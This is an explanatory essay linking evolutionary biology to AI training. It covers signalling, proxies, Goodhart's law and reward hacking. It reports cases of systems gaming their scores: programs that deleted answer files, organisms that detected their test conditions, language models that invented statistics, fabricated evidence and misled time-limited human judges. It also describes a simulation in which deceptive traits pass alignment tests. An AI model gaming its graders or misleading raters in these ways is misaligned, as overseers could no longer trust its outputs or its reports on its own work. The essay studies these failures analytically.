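An animal's survival often depends on what another animal perceives. Peppered moths rest on trees, where birds look for them. Dark moths were rare in Manchester in 1848, but by the end of the century, after soot had blackened the trees, they made up about 98 per cent of the local population. Pale moths returned once the air was cleaner. In the 2000s the geneticist Michael Majerus released nearly 5,000 moths in unpolluted countryside near Cambridge and found that dark moths were roughly 10 per cent less likely than pale ones to survive each day.

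When a bird eats a moth, the death is a real consequence, but which moth dies depends on what the bird can see. Appearance and reality still agree in this case, because being hard to see really does protect a moth. They differ when a feature signals something to the perceiver that isn't there. Many hoverflies have the yellow and black bands of wasps, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps also avoid these flies, which can't sting. This protection is weaker where the flies outnumber the wasps, because birds then learn that striped insects are often good to eat.

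A young common cuckoo pushes the other eggs and chicks out of a reed warbler's nest, and then needs as much food as a whole brood. In 1998 Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble reported that it gets the warblers to bring enough food with a rapid begging call that sounds like many hungry warbler chicks. When the researchers put a blackbird chick of similar size in a nest, the warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo. When the researchers also played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside the nest, the warblers brought the blackbird as much food as they would bring a cuckoo.

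Perception plays a similar role in courtship. In Kenya in the early 1980s, Malte Andersson lengthened the tails of some male widowbirds by gluing on extra feathers. More females then nested in their territories, although the males were no healthier than before.

### What keeps signals honest

If animals can benefit from misleading appearances, it is puzzling that other animals still trust them. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that some signals are reliable because they are a handicap that only an animal in good condition can bear. Many colleagues doubted that this could work until Alan Grafen modelled it mathematically in 1990.

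A simplified version has two kinds of male, healthy and sick, and females who prefer long tails. Let $B$ be what a male gains, in offspring, when females take him for healthy. A long tail costs a healthy male $c_h$ offspring and a sick one $c_s$. Only healthy males do better by growing one if

$$c_h < B < c_s$$

If growing the tail gains a male three offspring but loses him one when he is healthy and five when he is sick, a healthy male comes out two ahead and a sick one two behind, so females can trust the tail as a sign of health. This works only because sick males lose more. If both kinds lost one offspring, both would grow the tail, and females couldn't use it to tell them apart.

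Signallers can also differ in how much they benefit. In 1991 Charles Godfray applied this reasoning to chicks that beg from their parents. If calling harms every chick equally, but a meal benefits a hungry one more, only the hungry may find it worthwhile to call loudly. Later theorists, including Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom in 2001, showed that honest signals can even do the signaller little harm, provided that dishonest ones would do it a lot.

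The cuckoo gets around Godfray's condition. A warbler chick that exhausts its parents harms its siblings, including those its parents might raise later. A cuckoo chick has no relatives in the nest, so it can demand more.

Deceived animals can also become better at detecting the deception. In Australia, Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of superb fairy-wrens, and its chick's begging call is much like a young fairy-wren's. Naomi Langmore, Sarah Hunt and Rebecca Kilner reported in 2003 that the wrens still left about 40 per cent of these chicks to starve. They abandoned every chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which seldom uses fairy-wren nests and whose call is a poorer match. The cuckoo that the wrens meet more often is therefore the better mimic, as we would expect if each side had been adapting to the other. Regional differences also suggest such adaptation. Meadow pipits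 in Iceland, where cuckoos don't breed, reject fewer foreign-looking eggs than those in Britain.

Better discrimination has drawbacks of its own. Reed warblers often throw out a cuckoo's egg, but they will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size. In 1993 Arnon Lotem proposed that accepting every chick can be safer than learning to recognize one's own. If a bird learned what its young look like from its first brood, and that brood happened to be a cuckoo, it would learn the wrong appearance and reject its own chicks from then on.

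Natural selection can correct a perceiver's mistakes because the perceiver bears the consequences of them. A fairy-wren that raises a cuckoo loses part of a breeding season, so wrens that are easier to fool leave fewer young. A rater who approves a misleading summary suffers no comparable loss unless somebody notices.

### Taste, pain and other internal proxies

Animals learn from signals they receive during their lives, such as sweetness, pain and hunger. They can't learn from their final number of offspring, because they are dead by the time the count is complete. The signals are proxies that correlated with survival and reproduction in the past. They serve the same function inside the animal as graders do in AI training.

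Proxies such as pain often work well. Children with a rare inherited condition that leaves them unable to feel pain bite through their tongues and walk on broken bones. But a proxy can fail when the signal it detects no longer accompanies what it stands for. Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but supplies no energy. The human urge to breathe comes mostly from a build-up of carbon dioxide, which in ordinary air accompanies a shortage of oxygen. Someone who walks into a tank full of nitrogen goes on breathing out carbon dioxide, so they feel no need for air and can collapse within seconds.

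New environments produce many failures of this sort, which ecologists call evolutionary traps. In Western Australia in the early 1980s, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The brown, dimpled glass resembled the wing covers of a very large female.

Wolves learn partly from perceived results, which complicates the contrast between them and language models. A wolf learns much of its hunting within its own lifetime, from what hurts and what tastes good. Pain and taste are proxies that natural selection supplied, and the lives and deaths of earlier wolves tested how well they worked. Real consequences therefore act mainly on these proxies, and affect much of what the wolf learns only through them.

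### Whether fitness is a target or a measure

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out an argument that writers on AI risk often make using these proxies. Humans evolved under pressure to maximise inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts a gene's effects on relatives who carry it. But humans don't try to maximise it, and many use contraception. These writers infer that an AI might also end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded.

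Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, objects that selection targeted particular traits, not fitness. It favoured pale moths, then dark ones, then pale ones again, and fitness measured how strongly it favoured them. If a breeder picked out pale moths by hand, we could calculate a higher fitness for the pale variant, but we would say the breeder was selecting for paleness. Similarly, *concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each, which is why biologists can state the basic theory without the word "fitness".

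Sotala adds that selection doesn't even reliably raise average fitness. When a few bushes in a population evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, spend energy on wood and produce less fruit than the bushes did. Some bacteria evolve in a repeating cycle. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote kills its rivals. Making the poison then wastes energy, so bacteria that have stopped making it take over, followed by bacteria that have stopped making the antidote too. A strain that makes both can then invade again.

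On this view, we should expect people to want the things selection favoured wanting, such as sex, food and caring for children, and mostly they do. Sotala tentatively concludes that an AI trained towards one constant target might keep to it better than humans have kept to any target.

In a reply to Sotala, the commenter leogao accepts most of the biology but denies that the favoured traits are arbitrary. Moths darkened because dark moths survived better on sooty trees. If a population's colour changes whenever a different colour improves survival, then survival and reproduction are closer to the real target than any particular colour. Leogao argues that the Go program AlphaGo would also abandon a tactic once its opponents learned to counter it, while still being trained to win. Sotala answers that a win at Go always means holding more territory, whereas selection in the bacteria favours first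 one trait and then its opposite.

Each of them is right about a different question. Knowing that birds eat conspicuous moths is more useful for predicting which moths will be common after the factories close than knowing that selection has lately favoured dark ones. We also need the traits to describe what a moth is like, because nothing inside it represents a number of descendants. In the first premise, then, "what worked" means whatever left descendants in a particular place and time. It can change with the environment and with what other organisms do, unlike the conditions for a correct proof.

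In the same exchange, Sotala accepts a weaker form of the original argument, that a drive will keep operating after its effects have changed, whatever its role was when it evolved. Sotala rejects the inference that an AI's behaviour would therefore become unrecognisable. But leogao thinks the weaker form is enough to cause concern, because an abstract drive such as curiosity can lead to entirely new actions once new options become available.

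They also disagree about how much contraception changed. Sotala points out that foraging peoples limited their families by infanticide, so people have never had as many children as possible. Another commenter replies that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, since the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. That reply seems right about the burden on the mother, and it helps explain why cheap contraception could reduce birth rates even if people's wishes had stayed the same.

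*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a different objection, which resembles Scott Alexander's point about outer and inner loops. A genome can't specify an abstract aim that every adult will hold regardless of upbringing, so evolution's failure to make people want descendants above all else is weak evidence about what direct training can instil in a network. One reader proposed a closer parallel, the relationship between a person's reward circuits and the values they acquire over a lifetime.

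## Selection by breeders, computer programs and developers

Dog breeders and some computer programs also rely on selection, but a person's choice or a measured score determines which variants leave descendants. These cases therefore help separate the effect of the update from the effect of the score.

### Darwin's breeders and Muir's hens

In chapter 4 of *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin wrote that people "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas "nature cares nothing for appearances" except where they are useful to the organism. This is a large exception, which includes the stripes of a hoverfly and the call of a cuckoo chick. Darwin later added an apology for personifying nature, according to Darwin Online's side-by-side comparison of the editions.

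Darwin also complained that breeders seldom put the traits they select to use. They feed long-beaked and short-beaked pigeons the same food, and keep long-wooled and short-wooled sheep in the same climate. A breeder who likes long beaks can therefore produce them whether or not they help pigeons eat.

Measuring output instead of looks avoids some of this, but breeders can still credit the wrong animal. Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death. Suppose six hens share a cage, and an aggressive one lays 20 extra eggs a year while reducing the output of each of the other five by 10 eggs. A farmer who counts every egg correctly but ranks hens individually finds her 30 eggs ahead of her cage-mates and breeds from her, although the cage as a whole has lost 30.

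Starting in 1982, Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group, according to how the whole cage performed (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). Between the second generation and the sixth, annual mortality fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent, about the same as in an unselected line housed one hen to a cage. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

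Most of that gain came from longer lives. The hens survived 348 days of the year on average, up from 169, and laid on 68 per cent of days, up from 52 per cent. Longer lives alone would have raised the total to about 180 eggs.

The experiment had no line selected by the usual method, hen by hen, so we can't tell how much worse that method would have done. Housing relatives together probably helped too, because a gene that makes a hen attack related cage-mates harms birds that often carry the same gene. Still, these are large gains from a score that included the harm hens do to each other.

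### Programs that evolve

In digital evolution, a program keeps a population of candidates, scores each one with a "fitness function" and copies the best with random changes. The name is slightly misleading, because biologists measure fitness by counting descendants afterwards, whereas a researcher writes the fitness function beforehand to decide which candidates have descendants.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose the best of 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen, but they think the most common one in the field is probably a gap between what researchers measured and what they intended.

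Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by how high above the ground the block that had started lowest rose. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It fell head first, which swung its foot high into the air, and it scored almost ten times better than before without jumping.

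GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, scored candidate programs by the number of tests they passed. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code then gave every candidate a perfect score. These tests were automatic and consistent, but they didn't check everything the researchers wanted.

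Charles Ofria's case is closer to natural selection. His digital organisms were programs that copied themselves and competed for space, and those that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. He wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations without letting them evolve faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

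Replication rates eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs to match those of the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms now performed the speed-up tasks at random. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication in the population itself and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

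None of these systems calculated a gradient. Variation and a flawed score were enough to produce similar behavior, so reward hacking in language models can't be attributed to gradient training alone.

The problem persists in recent systems. The University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a student's simulated soft robot whose score rose and levelled off just as in a successful run. A video then showed that the robot was using a bug in the simulated physics to fly. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, a language model writes the variations. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) quotes a user whose run "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". An AI critic checks each experiment for known loopholes before the evolution starts, but reward hacks remain common.

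### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s and 1970s, make it possible to hold the score fixed and change little except the update. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version to adjust all the parameters of language models with up to eight billion of them. Each round has four steps:

1. The program makes 30 variants of the network by adding small random noise, $\sigma\varepsilon_n$, to every parameter of variant $n$.
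2. Each variant answers training questions and receives a reward $R_n$. It always writes its most probable token, so differences in reward come only from the noise in the parameters.
3. The program subtracts the average reward from each $R_n$ and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a standardised reward $z_n$.
4. It moves the original parameters $\theta$ by a weighted average of the noise:

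$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $N$ is the number of variants and $\alpha$ sets the step size. If three variants earn 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their standardised rewards are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The program moves the network towards the best variant and away from the worst, then discards all three.

The method is therefore a hybrid. It tries out whole variants, as natural selection does, but no variant survives, and the failures steer the next step as much as the successes do. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the formula for what it climbs. Before the rewards are standardised, the average step follows the gradient of

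$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \operatorname{E}\left[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

where $F$ is the expected reward of a single network. $F_\sigma$ is the average reward of the network's noisy neighbours.

A population of thirty variants can be enough to fine-tune a model with billions of parameters, even though moving the parameters in a random direction usually helps little. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a partial explanation, the finding that in fine-tuning the score curves in only a few directions of parameter space.

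The usual alternative to evolution strategies is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A program can check every answer. Evolution strategies outperformed GRPO on all seven models.

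Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the same models and got a different result. The table gives the percentage of Countdown puzzles solved.

| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
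| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

GRPO's result on the Qwen model differs almost fourfold between the two experiments. The details of the set-up evidently matter more here than the choice between the two updates, so neither table row is enough to determine which method learns better.

A more informative difference appears when a model can try a problem repeatedly. Ba and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO and with evolution strategies, using matched amounts of computing. GRPO usually gained more on a single attempt. But in 15 of 18 comparisons in the easier of two settings, it left models less likely than before training to get at least one right answer in 16 tries, and also in 32. Evolution strategies improved average results with one, 16 and 32 tries. With the same kind of exact check,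 GRPO tended to concentrate the model on fewer ways of solving a problem.

### Reward hacking under a different update

Qiu and colleagues also gave both methods a score that was easy to exploit. They wanted a seven-billion-parameter model to answer briefly, so they rewarded it according to how close its answer came in length to the shortest correct one:

$$R = -\left|\operatorname{len}(y)-\operatorname{len}(s)\right|$$

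Here $y$ is the model's answer and $s$ is the reference answer. For "Name one primary color", the reference is "Red", and any three-character answer earns the maximum.

Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. A large enough penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities prevented this. Models trained with evolution strategies reached similar rewards without the penalty and produced no such strings in four runs at each setting.

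Their explanation is that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of networks. Suppose a network that writes nonsense of the right length scores 1.0, but only one in five of its noisy neighbours does the same and the others score 0.3. The neighbourhood averages 0.44. A network that gives short, sensible answers might score only 0.8, but if its neighbours do about as well, evolution strategies will favour it. GRPO also samples each token at random, which gives it more chances to find a symbol that exploits the score.

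This is the best evidence here that the update can affect how training on a flawed score goes wrong, but it comes from one task and one model, and the researchers say they still lack direct evidence for the mechanism. If the mechanism is right, it protects only against fragile exploits. A habit that survives small changes to the parameters, as flattery might, would keep its high average score. GenProg's empty list is also a reason not to treat selection in general as safe.

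The noise may also weaken a model's older abilities. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on Countdown with evolution strategies lost about 10 per cent of its best performance on an older test of common sense, while one trained with GRPO stayed stable. The first model's parameters had moved about a thousand times as far as the second's. This movement resembles the random drift in the mutation model described earlier. But Ba and colleagues found that most of the movement had little effect on what a model could do, and that older abilities largely survived with suitable settings. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting, in which the model adapted too closely to a small set of training examples.

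### Selection between whole models

Developers also select among finished models. They test several versions, release one and build the next from it, while customers keep some products and abandon others. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this competition meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish organisms, he expected it to favour AI systems that seek power and their own survival.

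Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that a process can meet Lewontin's minimum conditions and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. They borrow Peter Godfrey-Smith's scheme, which places evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully traits are copied and how smoothly small changes alter fitness. AI development is unusual in several ways. Companies copy ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent tangle. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, and they can partly predict what a change will do.

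The two philosophers therefore compare AI development with domestication. Breeders can run a ruthless competition in which only the most docile animals reproduce, and the winners will be docile, because the result depends on the selection criterion rather than on how fierce the competition is. They accept Hendrycks's conclusion for a different case, in which AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

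This is a good answer to the claim that competition by itself produces selfishness, but it doesn't show how well developers can recognise the traits they want. The aggressive hen in the earlier example would win a competition that no farmer meant as a test of aggression. Similarly, a model can pass a test of obedience for reasons that don't apply when people use it.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, examined this second difficulty in a simulation. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief is a pair of numbers. The first, $a$, is how good the belief looks on a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its evaluators want), and the second, $v$, is its true value to the world. Models with better-looking beliefs contribute more copies to the next generation, and true value has no direct effect on reproduction.

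The Price equation tells us what to expect. In Eicher's simplest version, $a$ and $v$ follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread and correlation $\rho$. If selection acts only through $a$, the averages change as

$$\Delta\bar v = \rho\,\Delta\bar a$$

Each unit of improvement on the test brings $\rho$ units of true value, and the simulation fits this well. The final test score was about 0.4 whatever the correlation, but true value ended at 0.40 when the correlation was perfect and close to zero when there was none. Someone who saw only the test scores couldn't have told these two cases apart.

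Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but has negative value. Before selection, a share of

$$\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

of the beliefs are deceptive, which is 25 per cent at zero correlation and still 10 per cent at a correlation of 0.8. With no correlation, selection raised the share to 35 per cent. Selecting more strongly made the simulated population settle faster but hardly changed where it ended up.

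In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When 10 per cent of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. This probably overstates the rise, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also look good but have negative value, so they count as deceptive in the final figure. The most elaborate version significantly reduced deception without lowering test scores only when it combined mutation, changing tests, and evaluators that became better at detecting true value.

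These results assume that harm never affects reproduction. A real company may withdraw a model that causes visible damage, which would give true value another way to affect selection. This effect is weakest for harm that customers don't notice or that falls on someone else.

### Survival as the score

One response to all these failures is to do without a grader. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, blames flattery and reward hacking on training against proxies and proposes an artificial ecology instead. The proposal is theoretical so far. Small networks, initially with between 5 and 50 nodes, would live on a grid, receive streams of data and try to predict what comes next. Each has an energy budget $E$, which changes as

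$$E_{t+1}=E_t+\alpha\,C\,V-\beta K-\gamma, \qquad C=\frac{V_{\text{in}}}{V_{\text{repr}}}\,e^{-\text{error}}$$

$V$ is the volume of data processed, $K$ is the computation used and $\gamma$ is the fixed amount of energy a network uses by existing. $C$ is large when a network predicts accurately with few active nodes ($V_{\text{repr}}$) relative to the size of its input ($V_{\text{in}}$). A network that runs out of energy disappears. A network with enough energy, typically twice its starting budget, can produce a mutated copy and split its energy with it.

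The equation could be criticized as a fitness function that the researcher still writes. Zare grants that it is a criterion of selection and that the researcher sets $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but he compares it to gravity rather than to a teacher marking an exam. Reward hacking requires a gap between what someone measures and what they intend. He argues that the ecology has no such gap because the equation isn't a proxy for another goal.

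This is true in the same trivial way as it is of a count of wolf pups. But Zare does want something from the ecology, namely intelligence, and his own safeguards depend on that. He worries that a network could shrink to a single active node to inflate $C$, and calls this "gaming" the ratio. To prevent it, he requires

$$\alpha\,V_{\text{in}}\,e^{-\text{baseline error}} < \gamma$$

so that a trivial network with poor predictions earns less than it costs to exist. He also fixes the threshold at which a node counts as active, so that networks can't evolve a more convenient definition. In a world without an intended outcome, a one-node network that lived forever would be a success like any other.

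The safeguard also shows how easily a designer can leave a loophole. It omits $V$, which multiplies the energy gain in the main equation. With $\alpha=1$, $V_{\text{in}}=100$, a baseline error of 3 and $\gamma=6$, the left side of the condition is about 5, so the condition holds. Yet a one-node network that processes two units of data gains about 10 in energy, and it survives unless its computing uses more than 4 of that energy. Zare could correct this by including $V$, much as Krcah changed his measure of jumping, but someone first has to notice that the surviving networks aren't the kind the ecology was meant to produce.

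Even a flawless set of rules might favour simple organisms, much as natural selection left tapeworms without a gut. Zare concedes that his networks might survive by memorising short patterns or by using few resources and living on easy data. He expects competition and food chains to make them more complex, but this is a hypothesis he still plans to test in experiments.

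## What a training score records, and what its errors teach a model

Nearly all language model training relies on graders that make mistakes. Many of those mistakes do little harm, because training reinforces an error only if it tends to accompany something the model does.

### True value plus error

Write the score $s$ of an attempt as the sum of its true value $v$ and the grader's error $e$, all on the same scale:

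$$s = v + e$$

Whether training strengthens a behaviour depends on the covariance between the score and $z$, which is 1 for attempts that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. Covariances add, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s,z)=\operatorname{Cov}(v,z)+\operatorname{Cov}(e,z)$$

Suppose a model answers medical questions and sometimes makes a confident but unsupported claim. An answer without such a claim has a true value of 6, and the grader scores it correctly. The claim lowers the true value to 5, but it impresses the grader, who overrates the answer by 1.5 and gives it 6.5. If half the attempts contain the claim, the variance of $z$ is 0.25, so the covariance of $z$ with true value is −0.25 and its covariance with the grader's error is +0.375. Their sum is positive, so training makes unsupported claims more common.

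If their share rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the average score rises from 6.25 to 6.45 while the average true value falls from 5.5 to 5.1. This is reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, and can happen whenever a behaviour raises the grader's error by more than it lowers true value.

The size of an error matters much less than what it correlates with. A grader who adds two points to every answer is always wrong, but a constant has zero covariance with anything else. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about picking the best of several answers, since a constant error leaves their ranking unchanged.

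Random error also has zero covariance with behaviour on average, though not in any particular batch of attempts. A tired rater may happen to be generous to three answers that contain unsupported claims. Over many attempts these accidents cancel out, so they mainly cost time. Suppose half the attempts show a behaviour that changes the score by $d$, and scores otherwise vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. The measured difference reaches twice its standard error after about

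$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

attempts. With $d=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, that is 64 attempts. If noisier grading triples $\sigma$, it is 576.

A pass-or-fail grader that gives the wrong verdict at random one time in five similarly weakens the training signal without reversing it. If a behaviour raises the share of correct answers from 40 to 60 per cent, the share that passes rises only from 44 to 56 per cent.

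This reassurance depends on the grader making a fresh mistake each time. A reward model can instead repeat a mistake that began as chance. If raters happened to prefer answers with bullet points in a small sample of comparisons, a reward model trained on that sample may overrate bullet points in every answer it scores. The language model can then learn to use bullet points, because the same error recurs on every attempt.

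### Raters, reward models and model graders

Human raters make errors that a model can learn to exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people take shortcuts, overlook subtle mistakes and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A model trained on their ratings can learn to give such answers more often.

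They distinguish three scores that are easy to confuse: what developers really want, what a rater with limited time would say, and what the reward model predicts. If we call a rater's score $h$ and the reward model's score $r$, the total error divides into two parts:

$$r - v = (h - v) + (r - h)$$

The term $h-v$ is the rater's mistake, and $r-h$ is the reward model's failure to imitate the rater. A model that exploits only the reward model may write gibberish that any person would reject on sight. Exploiting the rater's mistakes is more dangerous because the people checking the model are likely to make the same mistakes and approve its answers, so developers may not find the problem by looking over a few of them.

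A language model used as a grader doesn't tire as a person does, but it still tends to favour certain features. Wahi describes a production system in which a program revised a model's instructions so that a model judge would pass more of the model's explanations. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

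Averaging scores from several judges reduces the errors that the judges don't share. If four judges have independent quirks, averaging halves the typical size of that part of the error. But it doesn't reduce a bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

### How a useful score becomes harmful

In the medical example, the score rewarded the wrong behaviour from the start. A score can also improve a model for a while and then make it worse, even if the grader never changes. Wahi shows this with a miniature system with only five possible outputs. The starting probabilities, true rewards and scores in the table below are Wahi's. The last two columns apply Wahi's formula at two strengths of optimisation.

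| Output | True reward | Score | Share at the start | Share at the peak | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| b | 0.50 | 0.45 | 30% | 13% | 0% |
| c | 0.90 | 0.80 | 16% | 55% | 20% |
| d | 0.40 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 25% | 47% |
| e | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 6% | 33% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Average score | | | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The score is nearly accurate for the three common outputs and very inaccurate for the two rare ones. Optimisation multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\lambda \hat R}$, where $\hat R$ is the output's score and $\lambda$ is the optimisation strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At first, this mostly shifts probability from the worthless output a to b and c, and true reward rises from 0.3085 to about 0.666. By then d and e are no longer rare, and further optimisation shifts probability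 to them from c, the best output. At $\lambda=20$, true reward has fallen to 0.398, while the score has kept rising.

The formula solves the replicator equation introduced earlier, with $\lambda$ as time. The average true value therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar v}{d\lambda}=\operatorname{Cov}(s,v)=\operatorname{Var}(v)+\operatorname{Cov}(e,v)$$

The variance is never negative, so it can only push true value up. True value falls once the grader's errors favour bad outputs strongly enough to outweigh the variance. The covariance depends on which outputs the system currently produces, so it changes from about +0.10 at the start of Wahi's example to −0.02 at the end. A grader can therefore do well when tested on an untrained model's outputs but do worse as training changes those outputs. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less accurate once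 people make it a target.

Picking the highest-scoring of several draws has the same effect without any training. With eight draws, the chosen output has an average true reward of about 0.68. With a thousand draws, e almost always appears and gets chosen, so the average drops to about 0.10.

Developers often limit this by penalising a model for moving far from its original probabilities. The usual measure of distance, $D$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new probabilities become easier to tell apart from the old ones. If the errors lie in a range of width $M$, the average error can change by at most $M\sqrt{D/2}$. This bound is loose. At the peak in the table, it allows a change of 0.76, but the actual change is only 0.13.

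It also gives little protection when the error lies close to where the model started. In a second version of the example, the grader gives 0.90 to the worthless output a, which the system already produces half the time. True reward now falls from the first step. Wahi also tries a method that can shift the probabilities only in a restricted way, as a stand-in for changing a model's instructions. This method ends with a true reward of 0.603 under the first grader and 0.042 under the second. How far a method can move a model therefore predicts the damage poorly unless we also know where the errors are.

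### Raters misled after training

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could make a model better at convincing people than at being right. In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts.

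For the question task, the researchers tried a reward model fitted to that task and a general one based on chatbot users' preferences. For programs, they observed that people usually try a couple of simple tests, so training rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. The table shows how the judges' approval changed and how often they approved a wrong answer before and after training.

| Score used in training | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
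|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. Instead, the trained model invented more plausible statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judge wrote. One passed the judge's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the judge's tests despite passing 58.3 per cent of the full set.

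These numbers are now much weaker evidence than they seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. The language model was given a version of the passage so short that, in 86 to 88 per cent of cases, it didn't contain enough information to settle the question. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

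When Chandna and colleagues restored the text missing from the passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller repairs, the result reversed. Training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing and the reward hacking did not return, so the original effect depended on more than the missing text.

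When a reward model can't see the passage, its score contains almost no information about true value. The score mainly reflects how convincing an argument sounds, so training mainly improves persuasiveness. In Wen and colleagues' control, a model trained on real correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong, which fits this reading. The experiment shows what happens when a model is trained on such a score, but it offers little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

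The correction is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. For the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain the model. The original paper's first author told them that judges in earlier work also lacked the full passage, and they replied that those judges had other aids. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead those people. They doubt only that the original study measured the effect of that incentive.

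Later experiments provide evidence of this incentive in other settings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. More than 80 per cent of the trained model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48 per cent on the baseline. In a marketplace test, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

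*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies a more direct incentive. The researchers trained models on 1,121 games based on cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and scored them only by how far they shifted a listener's belief. Each game had a fixed set of evidence, so invented evidence was easy to spot. Training made fabrication and several other misleading strategies more common. The score did not penalize falsehood, so the result shows what can happen when models are rewarded for persuasion alone.

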